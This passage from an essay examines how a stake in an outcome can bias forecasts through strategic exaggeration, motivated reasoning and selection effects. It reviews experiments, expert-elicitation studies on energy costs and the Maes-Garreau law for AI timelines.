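When a forecaster gains from a late date, his forecast of "late" is weaker evidence of late arrival, but it is not evidence of early arrival. The interested expert's "late" raised the reader's probability of late arrival from 0.5 to 0.58, rather than to 0.73. If his bias were so strong that he said "late" every time, the reader would stay at 0.5. His "late" would be evidence of early arrival only if he said it more often when it was false than when it was true, and a person who simply wants people to believe "late" has no reason to do that.

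The mistake is easy to make because people often hear the forecast first and learn about the stake later. A reader who has already moved to 0.73 and then drops to 0.58 is only taking back part of the earlier change, but the drop can feel like evidence for early arrival.

A reader's conclusion therefore depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who thought early arrival 80% likely before hearing the interested expert say "late" should still think it about 75% likely afterwards, and someone who began at 20% should end at about 16%. If both discount the expert's forecast in this way, they will still disagree nearly as much as before and will need other evidence to agree.

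The one real exception is faint praise. A job reference that praises an applicant only for being punctual and polite may do more harm than good, because a referee with anything better to report would have reported it. The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her co-authors call this being "damned by faint praise", and they worked out a version of Bayes' theorem that predicts when it happens. It happens only if the listener expects the speaker to have mentioned any stronger evidence they had.

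Suppose a funder is known to add about ten years to every forecast, and gives a date of 2060 to a reader who had expected 2055. Subtracting the ten years gives 2050, so the reader should move their own forecast a little earlier, even though the funder named a later date. This correction works only if the reader knows roughly how large the funder's bias is, and finding that out takes a statistical test on many forecasts, not a guess about one person's motives.

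## How does wanting a date change the date a person gives?

A stake can affect what a forecaster believes, and it can also affect what the forecaster says. To separate the two, write B for the date a forecaster privately believes. The part of the error that comes from the stake then splits in two:

F₀ − F = (F₀ − B) + (B − F).

As before, F₀ is the date the person would have given with nothing to gain or lose, and F is the date they state. Suppose the spinal-cord donor would have said 2050 without a stake (F₀), has come to believe 2056, and tells the journalist 2060 (F). Motivated reasoning accounts for six of the ten years between F₀ and F and strategic forecasting for the other four, and neither figure includes a selection effect.

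### Stating a date one doesn't believe

Take a forecaster whose honest median is m and who announces a date r. A simple model assumes that she picks r to make this score as large as possible:

−(r − m)² + k·r.

The first term is the penalty for announcing a date she doesn't believe. It is zero if she is honest and grows with the square of the exaggeration, so exaggerating by two years carries a penalty of 4 units and exaggerating by ten years carries a penalty of 100. The penalty might be a bad conscience, the risk that a colleague exposes her, or the credibility she loses if the date proves wrong. The second term is what she gains from the announcement, with each later year worth k units. If she gains from an early date, k is negative.

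The score is highest where one more year of exaggeration costs exactly as much as it brings in. That happens when −2(r − m) + k = 0, so she reports

r = m + k/2.

If the donor believes 2050 and k is 20, he says 2060. The extra ten years gain him 200 units and lose him 100, so he ends up 100 better off than if he had said 2050. Saying 2059 or 2061 would leave him only 99 better off.

The first year of exaggeration brings him a penalty of 1 unit and a gain of 20. In this model, then, anyone with a stake exaggerates at least slightly, because small exaggerations carry almost no penalty. A heavier penalty makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If the penalty for departing from his belief were four times as large, he would say 2052 or 2053.

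The assumption that every later year is worth the same is crude. For Open Philanthropy in 2016, the most convenient date fell between very early and very late. A forecaster in that position who believed in an early date would give a somewhat later one, and a forecaster who believed in a late date would give a somewhat earlier one. An outsider who checked only for bias in one direction would miss this.

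Even if the audience knows k and corrects for it, the donor has to keep exaggerating. If he honestly said 2050, the audience would subtract ten years and conclude that he believed 2040.

### When only reputation is at stake

A forecaster who doesn't care when a technology arrives may still distort the date. The economists Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts whose statements have no direct consequences for them but who want people to think they are well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani, 2006) applied the idea to people who forecast for a living. If the audience expects honest forecasts, these forecasters do best by shifting their own towards what everyone already believed.

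Suppose most people expect a technology in 2050, and a forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 2030. She gives the two equal weight and expects 2040. If she says 2040, an audience that trusts her will work out that her evidence pointed to 2030, and will later judge her by how close 2030 was. Because she expects the technology in 2040, she would rather they thought her evidence pointed there, so she has to say 2045, halfway between 2040 and the consensus. Her forecast is then five years closer to the consensus than the date she expects, even though she gains nothing from a late date.

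Audiences can learn to expect slanted forecasts, and then they stop believing precise dates. The theory predicts that forecasts will then become vague instead of slanted, with experts saying "sooner than most people think" without naming a year. One forecaster's vagueness may therefore have the same cause as another's caution.

Competition for attention has the opposite effect. Ottaviani's theory predicts that people will exaggerate their differences from one another in a contest where only the best forecast wins anything. If twenty pundits say 2050 and are right, each gets a twentieth of the credit, but if only one says 2035 and is right, that pundit gets all of it. So we can't tell from a funder's concern for reputation whether their date is too conventional or too bold.

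Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. Some participants reported on an unknown state of the world, and others rated how well informed the reporters were by comparing the reports with the truth. Reporters told the truth more often when the outcome was more uncertain beforehand, as the theory predicts. When one outcome is much more likely than the other, a reporter whose private clue points to the unlikely one still expects the likely one, so she hides the clue to protect her reputation. The participants also behaved in ways that the standard theory doesn't predict, so it is at best a partial account of how people behave.

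### Coming to believe a convenient date

The psychologist Ziva Kunda described motivated reasoning in 1990 as a conflict between wanting to be accurate and wanting to reach a particular conclusion. It requires no deceit. The best-known experiments on how a stake in an outcome changes a person's prediction use a mock lawsuit.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half the students played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a real judge, given the same pages, had awarded, and earned money or course credit for a close guess. Each pair then had half an hour to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560.

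Among students who received no further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average. The researchers had assigned the roles at random, so the plaintiffs were not people who already thought such cases were worth more. The students were also unlikely to be guessing strategically, because inflating a guess would have gained them nothing in the negotiation and lost them part of the reward for accuracy.

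The other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, and the gap between the two sides fell to $4,676. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. This suggests that the roles had directed students' attention away from inconvenient evidence until they were made to look for it. In the team's earlier experiments, simply telling students about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

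In another version of the experiment, some participants learned their role before reading the case and others only afterwards. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this experiment and again found fewer settlements among those who knew their role first. The data suggest that these participants gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side, and that this explained the whole difference. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. On this account, a donor who studied a field for years before investing in it should be less biased than one who learned about it from the scientists he was already paying.

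However, the effect was much smaller in the replication than in the original. Hippel and Hoeppner call their replication a success because the effect was in the same direction, but their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis that timing makes no difference. Timing is therefore much weaker evidence than the gap between plaintiffs and defendants.

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to remove the effect of a role. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes a study in which participants investigated a case of student cheating for either the university or the accused. Although the instructions told them to be objective, their judgements leaned towards their own side. Spamann (2024) prefers the neutral name "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning", because the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a motive. If that also holds for funders,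 someone who leaves a foundation may keep forecasting the same dates.

### Farmers and bakers

Students in the mock lawsuit knew they would have to argue their side, so they may have read the file for useful arguments and then guessed from what they remembered. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz ran an experiment in which nobody had to argue a side. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price, between £4,000 and £16,000. He told half that they were farmers, who earned more if the price was high, and half that they were bakers, who earned more if it was low. Everyone also received a bonus for accuracy, calculated so that honest predictions would pay best on average.

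Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did (standard error £123), excluding 13 students who admitted afterwards that they had not always reported their best guess. Including them reduced the gap to £390. Cautious students had a reason to bias their predictions in the opposite direction, as insurance. A farmer who predicted a low price, for example, would collect the bonus when her harvest sold badly. The true difference in beliefs may therefore have been larger than the measured one.

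The gap was still less than 4% of the possible range, and it was a poor guide to any one student's predictions. In a revised version of the paper, Mayraz (2013) reports that about 63% of farmers had an average prediction above the median, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A farmer made the lowest predictions and a baker made the highest.

Mayraz explains the result with a model in which people treat their own interests as if they were evidence. The person starts with the probability they would give each outcome if they had no stake in it, multiplies it by e^(ψ·payoff), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. ψ measures how wishful the person is. It is zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist, who overestimates the chance of bad outcomes.

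Suppose a donor would think early and late arrival equally likely if he had no stake, but late arrival is worth one unit more to him. If his ψ is 0.4, he multiplies the probability of late arrival by e^0.4, or about 1.49, and leaves the probability of early arrival unchanged. The odds of late arrival become 1.49 to 1, so its probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.60. The same wish has less effect when the evidence is strong. If he had started at 0.90, it would have raised the probability only to 0.93.

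The calculation has the same form as Bayes' theorem, with the payoff in place of new evidence. *Priors and desires*, the paper that sets out the model, points out that a change in someone's interests can therefore change their beliefs even when they have learned nothing new. For example, a donor's median forecast would move on the day he signed the grant.

If the honest probabilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each later year is worth a units, the model shifts the whole curve later by ψ·a·σ² years. If ψ·a is 0.02, each year seems about 2% more likely, relative to the year before, than the evidence warrants. A donor whose honest forecast is 2050 with a standard deviation of 10 years will then believe 2052. With a standard deviation of 20 years, he will believe 2058, because doubling the standard deviation quadruples the bias.

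This result is worrying for timelines, which are among the most uncertain forecasts people make. The wheat data fit the model, at least in direction, since the gap between farmers and bakers was £635 on charts that students found hard to predict and £269 on easier ones.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

Some economists think people choose how much to deceive themselves, weighing the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the harm of acting on it. If so, a larger reward for accuracy should reduce the bias. Mayraz raised the maximum bonus for accuracy from £1 to £2 for some groups and £5 for others. The best-known theory of this kind predicts that the gap would shrink to half its original size with the £2 bonus and a fifth with the £5 bonus. Instead, it rose from £298 to £560 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. The increase could easily be chance, but the data rule out a fall as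 steep as the theory predicted.

Five pounds is a small incentive, and each bonus level involved fewer than 80 students. Evidence from professionals suggests the opposite. *Analyst Forecast Biases and the Cost of Wishful Thinking* (Banerjee, Gondhi and Zhao, 2026) found that the same financial analysts reacted too little to news when forecasting a company's earnings and too much when forecasting its investment spending. The paper's explanation assumes that analysts enjoy overrating the quality of their information, and do so more when the resulting errors harm them less. Its model also predicts stronger overreaction at longer horizons. This evidence is indirect, because nobody observed what the analysts wanted to be true, but it suggests that a forecast decades ahead, with no penalty for years, could easily be wishful.

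### How general is the bias?

*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) gives reasons to doubt Mayraz's conclusion that wishful thinking probably affects all subjective beliefs. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed experiments in which researchers controlled which outcome people wanted and the people could not influence the result. Desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it, was less general than psychologists had supposed and depended on how the researchers asked the question. Krizan and Windschitl also found reason to think that wanting something can make people less optimistic about it, and they listed nine possible mechanisms.

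Much of the evidence for wishful thinking came from one kind of experiment, in which people guess whether the next card from a deck will win them money. Windschitl and colleagues (2010) ran five experiments to find out what was happening in these tasks. They argue that people often judge the chances realistically but favour the outcome they want when they have to commit to a guess. For timelines, this suggests that a funder who names a single year may show more bias than one who gives probabilities for several dates, even if their underlying views are the same.

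Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) tried to repeat the wheat experiment in *Farmers and Bakers* and got the opposite result. They recruited 181 people online and added a neutral group with no role. Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than farmers did, so people leaned towards the outcome that would have hurt them. Among farmers, only those comfortable with risk leaned towards high prices.

The earlier result did not replicate here, but this may not have been the same experiment. The only payments that Huseynov and colleagues describe are a fixed fee and a reward for predictions within $50 of the true price. If the farmers' profits were imaginary, the role gave them no reason to want a high price. If the profits were real, risk-averse farmers may have predicted low to insure themselves against a low price, which would also explain why the risk-tolerant ones behaved differently.

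The same team asked cattle producers, acting as buyers or sellers, to predict the market prices of bulls from videos. The producers were optimistic at first, but the bias disappeared when they also saw standard measures of each animal's breeding value. This fits Mayraz's model, in which a wish has less effect when the evidence leaves less doubt.

Experience may be less useful than information about the case in hand. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), who studied football fans' optimism about their favourite teams, argue that experience helps people tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones but also gives them more ways to justify the prediction they prefer. An experienced funder could rank technologies by how soon they will arrive better than a newcomer could, and still be too hopeful about the one he pays for.

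Together, the experiments make it likely that having a stake in an outcome can change what a person honestly believes about it, though they show that the effect is often small. Their conditions are also very different from those of research funding. A student who plays a baker for an hour has no reputation in baking and hasn't spent thirty years on it, so the effect on a real funder could be considerably larger. It could also be smaller, because funders can pay for good information.

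### Who joins and who pays

A selection effect alone can make a field's average forecast much too early. Suppose nine scientists honestly estimate when a technology will arrive, and their answers run from 2040 to 2080 in steps of five years. Their average is 2060, which happens to be correct. Only the three who expect success by 2050 think the field is worth joining, so a survey of the field will find an average of 2045. That is 15 years too early, although nobody in the survey changed their mind or gave a dishonest answer.

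A single funder choosing among several fields can also end up with a forecast that is too early. Suppose five technologies will all arrive in 2060, and a foundation's honest estimates for them are 2050, 2055, 2060, 2065 and 2070. If it funds the one it expects soonest, its forecast for that field will be ten years early. Its estimates were right on average, but it chose the field with the earliest estimate. A careful foundation could correct for this by moving its estimate for the chosen field later, towards the average of the five.

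Economists have used similar reasoning to question whether some apparent wishful thinking is irrational. Mayraz mentions a 2004 paper by Eric Van den Steen among the rational explanations for overoptimism. People who choose what they think is most likely to succeed will tend to be too optimistic about their choice, even if they are not generally too optimistic.

Random assignment rules out this explanation in the mock lawsuit and the wheat experiment, but it also means that neither measures how large selection effects are. Huseynov and colleagues found optimism among the risk-tolerant farmers in their experiment, and they conjecture that real farmers may be prone to it if people who like risk are more likely to take up farming.

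Selection doesn't always favour early dates. A patron may fund basic research because he thinks the technology is far off and shortcuts will fail, which is one reading of Paul Allen's decision to study the brain. But people who join a field to prevent a disaster may have the same early bias as people who join in hope of success, because they need to think the disaster is possible within their working lives.

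Scientists who come to doubt that the work will succeed may move to another subject, and later surveys of the field will then not include their doubts. Journalists who want a striking date will call people known for giving one, so those people's forecasts get more attention.

### What would look different

Each explanation makes different predictions about the same funder.

| Question | Strategic forecast | Motivated reasoning | Selection effect |
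|---|---|---|---|
| Does the private date differ from the public one? | Yes | No | No |
| Does paying for accuracy reduce the lean? | Yes, if the payment is large compared with the stake | Not in Mayraz's experiment | No |
| Did the view come before the stake? | The private view may have, but the public date changes once there is a stake | No, the belief changes after the stake appears | Yes |

A large enough payment discourages strategic forecasting because forecasters lose money by misreporting what they believe, so proper scoring rules are a natural remedy. The same payment does not correct for selection, because the three scientists who joined the field already believe what they say. It might encourage them to do more research, but they would start from the same hopeful estimates.

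A private forecast may still be biased if the forecaster has an audience to persuade. A programme officer writing an internal memo may want a larger budget, and so may skew the date for colleagues much as the director skews it for the public. Forecasts made in a low-stakes setting, such as an anonymous poll, make a better comparison with public ones.

The distinction between the date a person states and the date he believes can also fade with time. According to *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, arguments that people make in a partisan role come to mind more easily afterwards and can influence later judgements. One example is an auditor who has persuaded a client that her firm can help it succeed, and who must then report on whether the client is likely to survive. A donor who has defended 2060 at conferences for ten years will have rehearsed the case for it many times while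 rarely considering the case against it. He may have believed 2050 at first, but he could well say 2060 now, even in private.

People who join a field because they already expect it to succeed then acquire a stake in it. Suppose a scientist who expects success by 2045 joins and builds a laboratory. Ten years later, she has both her original belief and a reason to keep it. A forecast from before she joined would show that the belief came first, but not whether she has since given bad news as much weight as good.

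## Do experts with a stake in a technology forecast it differently?

The mock lawsuit and the wheat experiment could isolate the effect of a stake because the researchers assigned the roles at random. Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in fields like nuclear engineering, so to study real forecasters they have to compare experts who are close to a technology with experts who are further from it. Those who are close probably want it to succeed more than the others do, but they also know more about it, so either difference could explain a gap between the two groups' forecasts.

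### Insiders in technology surveys

Several governments ran large Delphi surveys in the 1990s to forecast new technologies. In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously in rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. Some of these surveys also asked people to rate their own knowledge of each topic.

*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) uses people's ratings of their own knowledge to compare top experts with less specialised ones in the German survey of 1993 and the Austrian survey of 1998. The more knowledge people claimed, the more optimistic they were. Top experts who worked in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, especially about whether an innovation would be realised, how original it was and whether it could lead its market.

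A stake would produce roughly that result, and Tichy names the experts' involvement as a cause. But he also thinks top experts underestimate how hard it is to put an invention into practice and get people to use it, a mistake they could make without having a stake. For example, a specialist in industrial lasers may know a lot about lasers but very little about how long factories take to replace their machines.

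The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, which seems to favour this explanation. In Mayraz's model of wishful thinking, a wish shifts a forecast most when the forecaster is very uncertain, and pioneering innovations are presumably the hardest to put a date on. The model would therefore predict more optimism about pioneering innovations, unless people had much larger stakes in the less pioneering ones. They may well have had, since a company usually has more money invested in next year's product than in a distant one.

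Software developers show a similar pattern. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which people in technical roles were more optimistic than managers about the effort that web development tasks would take. The review concludes that knowing more about a task can make an estimate less accurate. But developers do the work themselves and may want to look quick, so their estimates have the same two possible explanations as those of Tichy's experts.

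Tichy's comparison has other weaknesses. Many of the forecast dates were still in the future in 2002, so he could show that insiders were more optimistic than outsiders, but little about which group was more accurate. Participants also rated their own expertise. Tichy defends self-rating as a way to select experts, but people who rate their own knowledge generously may also be more optimistic about their field, whatever their stake in it.

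Surveys that include only insiders can't show whether insiders' forecasts differ from outsiders'. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed 22 people, recruited through the speakers at a biostasis conference and the speakers' professional networks, about preserving people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The researchers warn that such respondents are likely to be optimistic because they have financial incentives and chose to join the field. They also point out that some respondents' careers may depend on continued research funding, which presumably gives those respondents a reason to say that success is likely but needs more research first.

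### Judging forecasts that have come due

Britain ran a national foresight exercise in the same period, and *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) later assessed its experts' estimates. Once the forecast dates have passed, a researcher can compare the estimates with what happened.

If a panel's dates are medians, about half of the developments should arrive later than the panel said, even when the panel is unbiased. Suppose a panel gives dates before 2004 for 60 developments. If the panel is well calibrated, about 30 of them will arrive later than it said, although some of those may still arrive before 2004. A critic who expected all 60 by 2004 would wrongly conclude that the panel was too optimistic.

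The way organisers run a forecasting exercise can also affect the answers. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, complained that the British programme had exceptionally tight timetables, poor briefing and pressure to draw conclusions before anyone had fully analysed the data. Haste alone might make forecasts vary widely without biasing them in one direction. The Royal Society also complained that the programme did too little work on alternative scenarios, which could bias forecasts. People who imagine only one future tend to imagine the one in which the plan works, and they may do so even when they have nothing to gain.

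Comparing a panel's forecasts with outcomes shows how far off the forecasts were and in which direction, but not how much of the error came from the panelists' stake in the technology. To find that, a researcher would also need forecasts on the same questions from a similar panel with no stake.

### Nuclear engineers and the price of reactors

Energy researchers have better data on where experts work, though the experts they survey forecast costs rather than dates. The researchers use expert elicitation, a structured interview or survey in which specialists give probabilities. Forecasting a low future cost is optimistic in the same way as forecasting an early date.

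*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Díaz Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three such studies, with 67 experts from the United States and Europe. The experts estimated what it would cost in 2030 to build several types of reactor. Their median estimates averaged about $4,900 per kilowatt of capacity but ranged from roughly $500 to $14,000. After allowing for the type of reactor, the region and the assumed research budget, the team found that industry experts expected costs about 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts expected costs 14% higher than academics did.

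Industry experts gave the highest cost estimates, though they should have given the lowest if commercial interest made people hopeful. In Tichy's surveys, by contrast, business experts had been the most optimistic. Díaz Anadón and colleagues think that people in industry are more likely to consider rising labour and material costs, licences and permits, while academics are more detached from these less technical expenses. They give a similar explanation for a regional difference. Americans expected costs 22% lower than Europeans did, perhaps because Europe had built reactors more recently and had seen them go over budget. It's hard to think of a stake that would explain that gap as simply.

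A critic could still find motives that fit the results after seeing them. Academics may want reactors to look cheap so that governments keep funding reactor research, while companies may want them to look expensive so that governments offer subsidies.

After the two larger studies, 17 of the experts met to discuss the reasons for their answers, and only a few made even marginal changes. If they had disagreed only because some of them lacked facts, the discussion should probably have changed more answers. But people may dislike changing an answer they have already put on record, and nobody could gain ten years of construction experience in one meeting.

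### Who is more confident?

The same three researchers later pooled a much larger set of studies. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2017), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts’ Confidence*, used 16 elicitations of 169 experts on the costs of five energy technologies in 2030. Each expert had given a best case (P10, with a 10% chance that the cost would be lower still), a median (P50) and a worst case (P90, with a 10% chance that it would be higher). The team measured each expert's uncertainty as

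(P90 − P10) / P50.

An expert whose median forecast for the cost of electricity is 10 cents per unit, with a best case of 8 and a worst case of 14, has an uncertainty range of (14 − 8)/10 = 0.6. A much more confident expert, with the same median but a range of 9 to 11, scores 0.2. Dividing by the median allows comparison between technologies with very different costs.

Academics gave ranges about 12% wider than private-sector experts did. Public-sector experts also seemed less confident than private-sector experts, but that difference was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis.

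An expert can be confident without being optimistic, for example by being very sure that a technology will be expensive. The averages also don't show the large differences between technologies in the width of the ranges and in the best cases.

| Technology | Academics' uncertainty range, compared with industry's | Academics' best-case cost, compared with industry's |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | About 21% wider | Lower |
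| Solar | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Biofuels | No clear difference | Higher |
| Bioelectricity | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Carbon capture | No clear difference | Lower, but with only eight experts |

Nuclear experts therefore account for nearly all of the difference in confidence. Even that result is fragile, because the team's 2013 paper drew on most of the same nuclear experts and found no difference in the width of their ranges. In their best-case forecasts, academics were more hopeful than industry experts about reactors but less hopeful about biofuels, so working for a company could not by itself have predicted both differences.

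Nemet and colleagues suspect that experts in different sectors see different information. Companies had installed solar panels on a large scale in both the United States and Europe, so academics and industry could form a similar idea of the costs. Both regions had built far fewer nuclear reactors. But wishful thinking might also produce agreement over solar power and disagreement over nuclear power, since it has less effect when evidence is plentiful.

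How researchers asked the questions mattered more than who employed the experts. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, and in solar, nuclear and biofuels they also gave lower best-case estimates. A good interviewer may have prompted them to imagine breakthroughs. But the researchers did not assign the formats at random, and people willing to sit through a long interview may already take a broader view. Anyone comparing an industry survey with an academic one could easily mistake a difference in format for the effect of having a stake in the technology.

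### Energy costs fell faster than experts expected

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked earlier forecasts against the costs of energy technologies in 2019. They compared experts' forecasts with those from four kinds of statistical model, which project costs from either the amount of equipment installed or the passage of time, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The models' median forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included those costs more often. But for almost every technology, both sets of forecasts underestimated progress.

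The energy experts were too pessimistic, whereas a wish for success would have made them too optimistic. In the 2021 paper, Verdolini and her co-authors blame the error mainly on changes across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many forecasts for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

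The models serve as a rough control because formulas have no stake in low costs. They missed in the same direction as the experts, so a motive probably isn't needed to explain most of the error. A stake could still have made the experts more hopeful, and therefore more accurate.

The experts' narrow ranges are a more consistent problem. Meng and colleagues found that, in forecasts for 2030, elicitations generally gave narrower ranges than models did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts find experts often seriously overconfident, with the real values falling outside their ranges too often. If so, the private sector's greater confidence about 2030 costs is probably not a strength. That confidence doesn't necessarily come from having a stake in the technology either, since academics and officials could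 also be overconfident, but less so.

### Asking people what they want

An expert's employer is a poor guide to whether the expert has a stake in a technology. A professor may own part of a start-up, and an engineer at a large energy company may work on something the new technology won't affect. Suppose that having a stake makes people forecast a date ten years earlier, and that 60% of industry experts and 40% of academics have one. The average forecast will then be six years too early in industry and four years too early in academia. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a gap of two years and may conclude that stakes hardly matter, though the real effect is five times as large.

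A more direct method is to ask forecasters how much they would like each outcome. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability bias in foresight*, analysed six Delphi studies this way. Panellists gave higher probabilities to developments they considered desirable than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. This pattern is consistent with desirability bias, and it appeared in ordinary forecasting exercises rather than in experiments that assigned participants an imaginary stake.

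The pattern can also arise without biased forecasts. People may come to like a future because they expect it. Desirable developments may also be more likely because people work to bring them about. In a discussion on futurist Andy Hines's blog, Andy Hinesight, a commenter who appears to be Ecken points out that participants had no personal control over the events they forecast. That rules out the participants' own efforts as an explanation, but not the efforts of other people who wanted the same outcomes.

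Ecken and colleagues also found that the bias shrank over successive Delphi rounds, though it didn't always disappear. The rounds may help because panellists learn that others disagree. But a panel can also converge without becoming less biased. Suppose five people would all say 50% if they had no preference. Three want the development and say 70%, and the other two say 50%, so the average is 62%. If everyone then moves to the average, the people who want the development no longer differ from those who don't, but the panel's forecast is still 12 points above 50%. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer most when experts share a strong preference, which is likely on a panel of people who have all devoted their careers to the same technology.

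Wanting an outcome, feeling confident and claiming expertise often go together, as they may have done among Tichy's top experts. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, argued that researchers should move from comparing whole techniques, such as Delphi, to studying the processes within them. A survey that recorded desire, confidence and expertise separately could at least show whether insiders who don't much care about a technology are as optimistic as insiders who do. Desire is only part of a stake, though, since a programme manager who is privately indifferent to a technology may still lose her job if people stop believing in it.

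### Dates that depend on a budget

A forecaster can also make a date conditional on funding. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then funded American fusion research, published a plan with several possible schedules. It projected that a demonstration power plant would be running by about 1990 with the largest budget, or by about 2005 with a more moderate one. With the smallest budget, there might never be a plant.

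Congress never provided the money that the faster schedules required, so nobody can show that the 1990 date was wrong. Supporters can always blame the lack of funding. The schedule closest to what the government spent set no date. A forecast that depends on funding that never came is almost useless for measuring signed errors.

The agency needed Congress to believe that more money would bring fusion much sooner, and it made that case in the plan as a forecast. The plan may still have been honest, since research takes money and a single date that ignored the budget would have been less informative. A sceptic in 1976 could have asked the agency what intermediate results it expected within a few years at its existing budget.

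The nuclear elicitations also mixed forecasts with requests for funding. Most of the experts recommended an annual public research budget for nuclear power, then estimated costs at that budget, at half of it and at ten times it. The recommended budgets ranged from 1.5 to 20 times what governments were spending at the time. Either the experts' stake in the field influenced their recommendations, or people who understand reactors think governments underfund nuclear research.

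The experts' cost forecasts were less like an attempt to win funding. Díaz Anadón and colleagues estimate that the experts expected a doubling of public research to cut costs by about 8%, though the coefficient in their main equation implies closer to 6%. An expert exaggerating to win a larger budget would surely have promised more. This is only weak evidence of sincerity, since some of the research the experts wanted was meant to make reactors safer, and a cost estimate would not include that benefit.

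### Very little of this concerns funders

None of these studies separates the people who fund research from the people who do it. The pooled energy data divide experts into academia, the private sector and the public sector. Some of the public-sector experts may have managed research budgets, but the category could equally include government laboratory scientists, who spend them. In the nuclear paper, about 45% of the experts worked for public institutions, and their median cost forecasts were higher than academics' and lower than industry's. We can learn almost nothing about funders from the average of such a mixed group.

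Hines, a consultant, writes on his blog that clients have many times asked his team to remove forecasts they considered too negative, and that the events forecast often happened later. If this is typical, clients can bias a published forecast without changing anyone's beliefs, by choosing what is left out. But this is one person's recollection, and he may best remember the forecasts that came true. His clients were also paying for forecasts, rather than for research into a technology.

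The fusion plan comes closest to a funder's own timeline, although the agency had to ask Congress for its money and so also had a grantee's motives. A private philanthropist doesn't have to ask anyone for money, which removes one reason to promise early results. Pride in past gifts remains another, and there may be nobody in a position to demand a realistic schedule. Funders also learn about a field differently from the engineers in it, because they hear about many projects, but mostly from applicants who want their support. Results from engineers and professors may therefore be a poor guide to the forecasts of a donor such as Paul Allen, who would not have fitted any of the three categories.

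## Do AI timelines vary with what the forecaster stands to gain?

Since 1950, people have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, and researchers have grouped the forecasters by age, field and employer. If what forecasters stand to gain affects their predictions much, those who gain most from an early date should predict earlier dates than everyone else.

### Rescue just in time

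The oldest suspicion of this kind is that forecasters predict a technology will arrive in time to save them from death. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who hoped to become immortal by copying their minds into computers. She had collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each with the year its author would turn 70. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later recalled that the years matched in every case. But Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data, according to *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007).

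Kelly turned the idea into a law and named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and in about half of them it came before the predictor's death, assuming that everyone lives to 100. This supports the law only weakly, since few people live to 100 and, even if they all did, the other half of the predictions would fall after the predictor's death. The law is also looser than Maes's claim. A 30-year-old who expects the singularity in 15 years fits Kelly's law, although he won't need it to save him from death for decades.

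In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the stricter claim that people expect AI around the end of their lives. They used 95 timelines that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, had found in the literature. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die, and only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of that date. If the predictions had been spread evenly from 30 years before expected death to 30 years after, about 17% would have fallen that close. The predictions may have clustered slightly around expected death, but most forecasters didn't predict that AI would arrive just in time to save them.

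AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes another test on a version of the same data. If people predicted that AI would arrive in their own old age, a 30-year-old would put it about 50 years away and a 70-year-old about 10. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for mind uploading, which could directly save people's lives, unlike human-level AI.

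*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 if slowly. Anyone who believes that has a personal reason to hope for early AI. The data on age suggest that this hope hasn't influenced forecast dates much.

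### Always twenty years away

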